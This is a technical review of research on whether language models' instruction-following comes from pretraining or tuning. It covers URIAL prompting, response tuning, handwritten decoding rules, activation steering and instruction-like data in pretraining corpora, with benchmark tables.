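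The test of URIAL used 1,000 requests, 800 ordinary and 200 harmful. GPT-4 rated the answers to the ordinary requests on five qualities, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to the harmful ones, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, request in a template | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
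| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned (chat version) | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.89 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned (Instruct) | 4.36 | 4.87 | 4.29 | 3.89 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
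| Llama-2-70B, tuned (chat version) | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B scored higher on average than their tuned versions. The base Llama-2-7B scored lower than its tuned version, almost entirely because of safety. Three different examples worked equally well on Mistral-7B, and a single example was enough for Llama-2-70B to score 4.62.

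These results are strong evidence that a prompt can bring out much of an assistant's behaviour, but the ratings may be biased towards URIAL's style. The researchers modelled its examples on ChatGPT's answers and then used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges. People's preferences agreed with the GPT-based judgments in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, but people may like the same style.

URIAL's success also depends on which tuned model it is compared with. Mistral-Instruct wrongly denied that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name. The tuned Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Beating a tuned model with such faults doesn't show that a prompt can do everything good tuning can. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

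### Newer models and second questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and uses GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 10. Only 8% of the requests in the original URIAL test came from MT-Bench. The table shows results for seven of the nine models.

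| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
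| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL did better than the tuned version only on the first answer, and only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On follow-up questions, the tuned version did better for all nine models.

The gap was large for some of the most capable models. With URIAL, Llama-3-70B scored barely higher than Llama-2-70B on first answers and lower on second answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may differ between base models, and URIAL's examples were chosen using older models. The developers' tuning had probably improved as well. From version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B, the tuned model's first-answer score rose from 7.31 to 8.06, while the prompted model's fell. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from abilities the prompt failed to bring out and how much from abilities that tuning added.

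Llama-3-70B did especially badly with URIAL on mathematics, scoring 3.80 compared with 7.35 for the tuned version. On the humanities, the scores were 8.00 and 10.00. The larger gap in mathematics fits the idea that a prompt can supply a style more easily than a skill. But missing skills can't be the whole explanation, because the gap for GPT-4 was small on mathematics (5.98 and 6.80) and large on the humanities (5.93 and 9.95).

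The second answers are weak partly because none of the examples includes a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. Mistral-7B-v0.2 improved only from 5.55 to 5.68.

### What the prompt contributes

Some of URIAL's success came from how the researchers had the model pick tokens. They always took the most probable token, after lowering the probability of tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on its first answers without URIAL and 7.00 with it. More random sampling could make the base model much worse. The tuned version did well with every setting Zhao and colleagues tried, because tuning had made good answers likely enough that the model still produced them when sampling was somewhat random.

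The prompt made a bigger difference on AlpacaEval, where Mistral-7B-v0.2's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 2.9% without examples to 8.2% with URIAL. A model can apparently score fairly well on a 10-point scale and still lose almost every comparison with a strong model.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the examples to see which parts mattered. The written rules in the system prompt had little effect on MT-Bench scores. The scores below are for first answers with URIAL's three examples.

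| Content of the examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers from another category | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-and-answer pairs, even though they don't directly demonstrate how to match a response to a request. The prompt therefore seems mainly to show what a good answer looks like, while the base model already knows how to connect a new request with a suitable response. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that the ability to follow a user's intent comes from pretraining.

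A prompt can also disrupt the connection between questions and answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 when the researchers added three examples to URIAL. When they moved each answer to the next question, the score fell to 2.13. So the model does use the relation between questions and answers that the prompt shows, even when that relation is wrong.

Another test suggests that URIAL mainly affects the beginning of an answer. Zhao and colleagues took 25 written responses and compared Mistral-7B-v0.2's next-token probabilities with and without the prompt. The probabilities differed considerably for the first few tokens and were almost identical after that. Once an answer is under way, its opening seems to guide how the base model continues. By contrast, a model tuned on only three examples differed from the base model throughout. Prompting and tuning therefore affect a model in different ways, even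 when their scores are similar.

### More examples, and tuning on the same ones

To test whether using more than three examples would close any remaining gap, Zhao and colleagues drew extra ones from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers generated by a strong language model. They put up to 50 in the prompt of Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 in that of Llama-3.1-8B. Scores for the first answer rose but levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, while scores for the second answer fell below those of the base model without examples. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval also levelled off, rising from 3.0% without examples to 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty.

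Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding them at random. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and kept the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. But the researchers had selected the examples by their effect on the same MT-Bench questions. On AlpacaEval, the three additions raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

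The developers' tuned models were trained on far more data than fits in a prompt, so Zhao and colleagues also tuned both base models themselves, using SkillMix examples. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, tuning and prompting produced almost the same first-answer scores with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt.

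With so few examples, tuning had no clear advantage over a prompt on single questions, as the elicitation view predicts. But with more examples, tuning kept improving the scores after prompting had levelled off. Tuning also improved answers to follow-up questions, although every training example was a single exchange. Putting the same kind of examples in a prompt made those answers worse, so tuning must do something that prompting with examples does not.

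### Recovering a tuned model's answers

Two models' scores can be close even when their answers differ considerably. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether a base model could produce the same answers as its tuned version. They argue that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out.

They tested Llama 2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion weights, on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. To compare two answers, they reduced the words to stems and divided the number of shared stems by the total number of distinct stems across the two answers. They sampled five answers from the prompted base model and used only the one closest to the tuned model's answer.

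With the best prompt tested, Llama 2 reached a similarity of 0.33 on the open-ended questions, compared with an average of 0.34 among the tuned model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The paper concludes that tuning captures useful behaviour of the base model but does not extend it.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the best prompt included a summary of the tuned model's answer, so the base model had to expand and format content it had been given. The test also counted the closest of five attempts, which is a weaker standard than evoking the behaviour consistently. On the controversial questions, the average similarity over all five attempts was only 0.25.

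The simpler prompts are more informative. On the same questions, Llama 2 without examples reached a similarity of 0.11 to the tuned model's answers, counting the closest attempt. URIAL with its original examples raised this to 0.24, and Mistral-Instruct, a separately tuned model, reached 0.25. A general prompt that did not reveal the answers therefore brought the base model about as close to its tuned version as another tuned model was. GPT-4 still rated the base model's answers less helpful, at 2.21 without examples and 4.00 with URIAL, compared with 4.78 for the tuned model.

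Lake and colleagues also found that most of what the tuned model left out was unhelpful. The base model usually argued for yes or no, while the tuned model more often presented both sides. The tuned model's longer answers combined useful points that the base model had spread over several attempts. Those points probably came from pretraining. But a user who asks once gets a better answer from the tuned model, and combining the points is a bigger change than adding a polite opening.

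Evidence from newer base models is thinner. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares sample outputs from the base versions of Qwen3 and Llama-3. Qwen3 broke tasks into ordered lists and kept to a consistent persona, while Llama-3 often repeated generic definitions or echoed the prompt. The paper calls Qwen3 more "alignment-ready" based on these examples rather than a measured score. If the difference holds more widely, how much a prompt can achieve depends heavily on the base model's pretraining.

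## Instruction following from training that did not teach it

LIMA used few examples and URIAL used only a prompt, but both gave the model examples of requests paired with good answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of this setup. They tuned models on answers without the requests, then on one narrow task such as writing poems, and finally replaced training with three handwritten rules. If a model still follows instructions after a part is removed, it did not need that part.

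They compared each model with a version of the same base model tuned on LIMA's examples in the usual way. Untuned Llama-2-7B won only 2.4% of the time in this test. In the researchers' experience, typical base-model output wins a low single-digit percentage of the time, and models with reasonable responses win more than 10%.

### Responses without requests

The first experiment used response tuning, which trains a model on the responses from an instruction-tuning dataset but leaves out the instructions. For an instruction $q_i$ with response $a_i$, the loss term $-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid q_i)$ becomes $-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty string. Instruction tuning can teach a model both what good responses look like and which response belongs to which request, but response tuning can teach only the first, because the model isn't given a request until it is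 tested.

Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, and response-tuned OLMo-7B-Feb2024 won 43.7% of comparisons with its own. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore did not require pairing requests with responses. But the pairs still helped, since the instruction-tuned models won more often.

Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways information about requests might have entered the training. The markers around each turn contained the words "user" and "assistant", which a base model may associate with answering questions. Replacing these words with "A" and "B" lowered the win rate only to 41.8%. Some responses also began by restating the request. GPT-4 found 99 such cases among the 1,030 and rewrote them without the restatement. OLMo's win rate on the rewritten data was 43.3%, though it varied more between training runs.

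### Why responses might be enough

The researchers' explanation relies on what they call the response ranking capability, which means giving a response that answers the instruction a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did this in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than its instruction-tuned version (77.4%). For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% for the base model and 74.3% for the tuned one. The base models could therefore already match responses to requests about as well as the tuned ones.

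A simplified case shows how response tuning could build on this. Suppose it multiplies the probability of every assistant-like response by the same large factor, whatever the request. If a tiramisu recipe was more likely than a poem after a request for tiramisu, it still is. But both are now more likely than another request, which is what the base model would have written. Real tuning won't raise all responses equally, but it doesn't have to teach which response fits which request for the right one to become the most likely.

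The ranking test is fairly easy. A response about tiramisu shares words with a request about tiramisu, and a model could rank it higher for that reason without treating the request as an instruction. A harder test would compare two responses on the same subject, only one of which does what the user asked. However, the ranking test compares the probabilities of whole responses, which favours short ones, so the 80.4% may understate how well the model matches responses to requests by content.

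### An independent test on newer models

An, Kim and Kim (2024) developed response tuning at about the same time, in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They trained four newer base models on the responses from Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA. Three students rated the models' responses to 805 requests as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. The researchers also used InFoBench, which breaks 500 instructions down into separate requirements, to measure the share of requirements each model met. The table gives results for a version of the Alpaca data with answers from GPT-4.

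| Base model | Unacceptable, untuned | Unacceptable, instruction-tuned | Unacceptable, response-tuned | Requirements met, untuned | Requirements met, instruction-tuned | Requirements met, response-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% | 2% | 36% | 77% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 1% | 5% | 28% | 79% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 1% | 5% | 34% | 75% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% | 60% |

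The human ratings confirm Hewitt and colleagues' main result. The gap was wider with the Dolly responses, where people rejected 16% of the response-tuned Gemma-2-9B's answers and 3% of the instruction-tuned version's.

Response-tuned models also missed more of the details in a request. One user wanted exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by two keywords in brackets with a semicolon between them. The response-tuned Llama wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. The instruction-tuned version used the requested format. So paired examples seem to matter more for obeying exact requirements than for giving a broadly suitable answer.

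Refusals are a harder test, because the model must tell which requests call for them. An and colleagues added 500 refusals, without the unsafe requests that had prompted them, to 1,000 Alpaca responses. After training on this mixture, Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 42% without the added refusals and 92% when trained on requests paired with responses. Mistral-7B-v0.3 reached only 49%, compared with 89% for paired training. Some refusals also hinted at the missing request by naming what the assistant would not help with, such as violence towards animals. Pairs may matter more here because helping and refusing are both normal for an assistant, and the model has to choose between them.

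The researchers also tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles, none of which were written as answers. The tuned model responded appropriately to a wide range of requests, in the concise style of the articles. However, GPT-4o had first rewritten the passages in an assistant's friendly, conversational tone, so they still contained some information about how an assistant writes.

Every untuned model had a higher average score across six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning than any of its tuned versions. Both kinds of tuning made the models use abilities they already had when someone asked, without making them better at the underlying tasks, at least on these tests.

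### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows a model good answers on many subjects, so Hewitt and colleagues next tested whether that was necessary. They tuned models on pairs of requests and responses from a single task, then gave the models the same general requests as before. The poetry data, for example, contained 571 requests of the form "Write a poem called X", each followed by the poem.

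| Tuning data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code (374 examples) | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Maths word problems (1,000) | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems (571) | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes (1,000) | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games (1,000) | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Even when tuned only on poems, the models mostly answered ordinary requests in ordinary prose, though their responses showed some traces of the training task. The maths-tuned model used the style of its training data for requests that resembled maths problems. Its other responses looked normal except that they often ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how the maths dataset marks a final answer.

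Chess was the exception. The model tuned on chess games answered almost every request with a list of moves, including a question about how the US states got their names. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games begin in one of a few ways. The model learns to start with a move such as "1. e4" whatever the request, and the most likely continuation is then the rest of a game.

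A comparison with recipes supports this explanation. Every recipe in the data began with a hyphen, and the recipe-tuned model also began its answer about the states with one. But a hyphen can introduce any list, so the model could still list states and the origins of their names. A model that has begun its answer with "1. e4" cannot return to the question in this way.

The chess data is also unusual because its inputs are just the two players' ratings, which hardly affect the moves. This can't fully explain the failure, because models learned to follow instructions through response tuning, where the input is empty.

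The single-task results alone don't settle where the ability came from. The poetry data still pairs requests with responses that fulfil them, so it could teach a model to act on the user's text, though not how to answer a question about geography. A model tuned for one job may still act as a general assistant. Hewitt and colleagues recommend that developers test such a model for safety as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

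### Three rules instead of training

In the last experiment, Hewitt and colleagues left Llama-2-7B's weights alone and adjusted its probabilities with a small program. At each step, they multiplied the base model's probability for every token $w$ by a probability computed from handwritten rules:

$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

$x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rules assign each token a score $r(w,x)$, and $p_{\text{rules}}$ is proportional to $e^{r(w,x)}$. A score of $-5$ therefore makes a token about 150 times less likely relative to a token that scores zero.

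The first rule steadily raises the score of the end-of-text token as the response gets longer, which makes the model more likely to stop. The token's relative probability is about 400 times higher after 100 tokens and 160,000 times higher after 200. The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It lowers the probability of "I", "We", "What", "should" and pieces of the turn markers, and raises that of line breaks, exclamation marks and symbols used for lists and headings. The researchers included "I", "We" and "should" because the base model used them to begin refusals to harmless requests. The third rule discourages repetition by applying a penalty of 1.5 to tokens that have already appeared. The code printed with the paper appears to count tokens in the request too, which would discourage the model from repeating the request.

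With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about the same as with the best single-task tuning. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the stopping rule, 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the 15 token changes. The base model apparently fell short in large part because it didn't stop, repeated itself or started badly.

This is the strongest of the three experiments in favour of pretraining, because the rules contain no information about how to answer any particular request. Whatever made the responses relevant to the requests must have come from the base model. The rules did draw on human judgment, since the researchers adjusted them by hand using 56 requests that were not in the test. But fifteen token scores and two simple formulas can contain little information about how to follow instructions.

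A 24.4% win rate means that the judge preferred the rule-based model's response in about a quarter of comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples. It doesn't measure how many instructions the model followed or how well it followed them, and its opponent sometimes gave poor answers too. When asked about the names of the US states, the rule-based model described the country's size, population and early settlers. The answer was coherent and on a related subject, but the published part doesn't explain the names. The researchers print three responses and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good, though they say that many others were more reasonable.

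The three experiments show that a model can reach a basic level of instruction following without paired requests and responses, without good answers to a wide range of requests, or without any training of its weights. They don't show that it can match an instruction-tuned model this way. They also provide little evidence about requests whose meaning is unclear. And since Llama-2-7B may have seen instructions with answers during pretraining, "did not teach it" applies only to what the researchers did afterwards.

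### Adding an instruction to a model's activations

Other researchers have looked for instruction following inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation steering, researchers add another vector to these activations while the model generates text, to make a particular kind of output more likely.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built such vectors for individual instructions. They took a set of requests and made a second copy of each with an added instruction, such as a demand for JSON, a structured data format. They then recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

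$$v_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_l(x_i^{+})-h_l(x_i)\right).$$

Here $h_l$ is the activations at layer $l$, $x_i$ is a request, and $x_i^{+}$ is the same request with the instruction. Averaging over many requests should cancel out their subjects and leave what the instruction contributes. The researchers added the resulting vector at one layer for each token. For instructions about format, they chose the vector's strength so that the activations matched the average for prompts with the instruction.

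One study tested four instruction-tuned models on format instructions from IFEval but left the instructions out of the prompts. The models satisfied about 10% of the instructions by accident, and about 30% when steered by adding a vector to their activations. When the instructions were in the prompt, the models followed 60% to 90% of them without steering, so steering reproduced only part of the effect of the written instruction. A single average vector also can't represent some instructions, such as a request to end with a particular sentence, because the sentence differs each time.

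The vectors seem to represent a kind of output more than an instruction. The vector for JSON made opening brackets and the word "json" more likely. The vector for avoiding a certain word also made that word more likely, so to keep the word out, the researchers had to subtract the vector for including it.

In the test most relevant to the dispute, Stolfo and colleagues computed format vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and added them to the base models. The base models then followed the instructions more often, whether or not the prompt included the instruction. If tuning had created an entirely new internal representation of these instructions, the base models would probably not have responded to it correctly. But in the 2-billion-parameter model, the tuned version's vectors worked better than the base model's own, so tuning had apparently made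 the representation more effective.

This evidence covers only narrow constraints on format and length, not the broader ability to recognise what a user wants. Steering also made the models in this study repeat themselves or write nonsense in some cases, and *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes such loss of quality as a common problem when steering is too strong.

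### Moving a capability from one model to another

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer a capability between models of different sizes with a method called UNLOCK. They first recorded a source model's activations with and without the desired behaviour, for example by prompting it either to reason step by step or to give only the final answer. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction. They then ran the source and target models on the same questions and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. They used this map to convert the direction and added the result to the target's activations at every layer, without changing the target's weights.

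The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for four target models. In the first and last columns, the prompt asks only for the final answer.

| Target model | Source of the direction | Prompt for the answer only | Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | Answer-only prompt with UNLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2% | 64.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
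| gemma-2-9B | gemma-2-2B | 3.0% | 66.6% | 60.1% |
| gemma-2-2B | gemma-2-9B | 5.8% | 13.3% | 9.5% |

UNLOCK helped most where a prompt could already bring out step-by-step reasoning. In the clearest example, a direction taken from the small gemma model raised the large one's accuracy from 3.0% to 60.1%, although the small model reasons poorly even when prompted. The small model could hardly have supplied that skill, so the large one must already have had it. The direction taken from the large model did little for the small one, which seems to have lacked the skill.

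The method can sometimes do more than a prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues took the difference between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B and applied it to the base version of Qwen3-14B. With the same step-by-step prompting throughout, the larger model's accuracy on the maths problems in AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the post-trained Qwen3-14B. So a model may have an ability that a prompt fails to bring out. This matters for the tests of URIAL, where base models fell short of tuned ones on some tasks.

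The researchers acknowledge they lack a good way to tell in advance which abilities are already present. They had expected abilities that depend on post-training to transfer less well, but maths reasoning transferred in Qwen3, while simple step-by-step reasoning transferred poorly in the small Gemma model. Without an independent test, they risk calling an ability dormant just because it transferred.

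These experiments are about reasoning, so they support claims about instruction following only by analogy. In the GSM8K test, the steered models did better by not following the prompt, since they wrote out their reasoning when asked for only the answer.

### Where tuning changes a model

If tuning only brings out existing abilities, one might expect it to leave most of a model's internal processing unchanged. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave both versions the same inputs and scored how similarly each layer arranged them, based on whether inputs close together in one version were also close together in the other. A score of 1 means that the arrangements are the same except for rotation and overall size.

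For the largest OLMo2 model, the score stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer, so the two versions were much alike even where they differed most. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the later layers differed when the input was an instruction but not when it was ordinary web text. One would expect this pattern if tuning mainly changed how a model turns its understanding of a request into a response.

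But large changes in a layer don't prove that it matters most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also trained small sets of added weights in selected parts of the OLMo2 models. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when they trained only one fifth of the layers, away from both ends, and 28% when they trained all of them. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% when they trained only the last fifth and 19% when they trained all layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) likewise found that tuning changed the weights most in the upper layers, while changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with better performance.

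Zhao, Gong and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by replacing blocks of layers in one version of a model with the same layers from the other. On MMLU's exam questions, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These effects are too small to locate an ability confidently. MMLU and GSM8K also measure knowledge and maths, so neither result shows which layers a model needs to follow an instruction. A better test would swap the same blocks and measure whether the base model starts answering requests or the tuned model stops.

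## Instructions already present in the pretraining text

Response tuning and the three handwritten rules worked because the base models could already connect a request with a suitable answer. They didn't necessarily learn this from plain prose. A web crawl also collects help forums, manuals, recipe sites and quizzes, and one made since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may include chatbot conversations that people have posted online. Some developers also add instruction data to the pretraining text on purpose. A base model that learns to answer requests after very little tuning may therefore have already been trained on many examples of requests and answers.

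The T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, questioned whether a model's practice at tasks during pretraining is really implicit, a year before ChatGPT existed. Sanh and colleagues noted that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, which is just what someone would collect to train a model on quizzes. They conjectured that such explicit tasks play a large role in zero-shot generalisation, but did not test the idea. They did check that the test data for their held-out tasks had not leaked into T5's pretraining corpus, but the corpus could still have contained many similar questions.

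Hewitt and colleagues got similar results with OLMo-7B-Feb2024, so deliberately added instruction data is unlikely to explain their findings. But OLMo's developers had ruled out only data they added intentionally, and they could still have collected many requests and answers with the rest of the web.

OpenAI presented GPT-3 more than two years before it released ChatGPT, so GPT-3's pretraining text couldn't have included ChatGPT transcripts. Those transcripts therefore can't explain why GPT-3 improved so much when researchers tuned it on its own outputs, though quizzes and forums in the pretraining text still could.

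### Translations that nobody added on purpose

Translation is convenient to trace because software can recognise it. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the 780 billion tokens on which Google had pretrained its 540-billion-weight model PaLM. They used a language tagger to find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then searched these for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning. They found more than 30 million translation pairs. Only 0.34% of the documents and document fragments contained a pair, but there were thousands of pairs for every language.

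Some of these pairs looked like prompts. Researchers usually ask a base model for a translation by writing "English:" before the original sentence and "French:" where the translation should go. Briakou and colleagues found that this was one of the most frequent formats in the corpus, and concluded that translation is not truly zero-shot for any of the 44 languages.

They also found labels in the target language itself, such as "Français:". Prompting the full PaLM model with these labels raised its average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters. Most of the gain came from writing in the right language, which PaLM did 97% of the time with the new labels and 69% with the old ones. The original prompt had therefore understated the base model's ability.

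To measure how much the pairs mattered, the team trained smaller models from scratch, with and without them. Text containing translations made up about 0.5% of the training examples, and for the models trained without the pairs, the team replaced it with other bilingual text. The table shows average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Model size | Examples in the prompt | Full data | Translation pairs removed |
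|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion weights | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion weights | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion weights | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Removing one two-hundredth of the smaller model's data cut its zero-shot score by more than half. This is good evidence for the T0 conjecture, at least for one task at one size. The larger model lost much less. It still scored 17.3 zero-shot after the researchers removed all the text their tagger had classified as bilingual or non-English, although some non-English text probably remained. Larger models may be better at learning a task from scattered or indirect evidence. If so, removing the pairs would matter even less for PaLM itself. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the 8-billion-weight models were probably undertrained.

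The experiment also covers only one task. Requests and their answers are harder to remove from a corpus because no simple tool can identify them the way a language tagger identifies French.

### Practice in ordinary prose

A model might learn to use its prompt even from a corpus without any recognisable tasks. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that prose often repeats a pattern. A medical abstract may mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a sentence later, "infant mortality in 2013". Chen and colleagues call two such phrases a parallel structure. A reader who has seen the first phrase can guess that the second will end with a year, much as a model works out a task from worked examples.

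To find these structures, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on the first phrase and measured whether it had become better at predicting the end of the second:

$$\alpha=\log p(x_2\mid c_2;\,w')-\log p(x_2\mid c_2;\,w).$$

Here $x_2$ is the last token of the second phrase, $c_2$ is the text before it, and $w$ and $w'$ are the model's weights before and after the step. A high $\alpha$ means learning one phrase helped with the other. In the highest-scoring pairs, the researchers replaced $x_2$ with a random token. They then continued pretraining GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. They tested these models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, with 64 to 128 worked examples in the prompt.

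Damaging the parallel structures reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 51% on average, compared with about 2% for damaging the same number of tokens at random. Exact repetition explains only part of this, because accuracy still fell by 38% when the researchers left repeated phrases alone. The models kept the underlying skills, such as changing a verb's tense, but became worse at working out from the prompt which task to do. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, they did as well as the models trained on randomly damaged text.

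This suggests that a model doesn't need explicit tasks in its pretraining text to learn from examples in a prompt, which is the ability that URIAL relies on. It is weaker evidence about following an instruction without examples, which Chen and colleagues did not test. They also started from models that could already learn in context, and training on random tokens may have removed this ability. A model that had never seen parallel structures might have acquired it in another way. The largest model had only about 1.5 billion weights.

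### Instruction data added by developers

In late 2023, technical reports began to mention training data chosen with later tests in mind. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists several cases. The developers of Qwen, MAP-Neo and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues chose an earlier version of Olmo because it lacked such data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to resemble question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mixtures of text by testing how different ones affected benchmark scores, which can favour text that resembles the benchmarks even if nobody adds instructions.

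All of these count as base models. To estimate how much the new practices mattered, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. After they used a regression to adjust for pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU's exam questions and 19 points higher on GSM8K's maths problems.

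The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' lead disappeared. They could also recreate the lead by fine-tuning only some of the older models. The researchers conclude that newer models did better mainly because they had already been trained more on the kind of task in the test.

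Another of their experiments suggests that part of this practice concerned the format of the question. On the standard versions of HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, a model's answer is the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no clear advantage. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation, because both versions had the same content.

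The maths result is harder to interpret. The fine-tuning data contained 200 million tokens, close to the size of FLAN's whole tuning run, and the models trained on it three times. That is enough training to teach new skills, so the older models may have caught up by learning those rather than by getting used to a format. The study also used a model's date as a stand-in for its training data, which is mostly unpublished.

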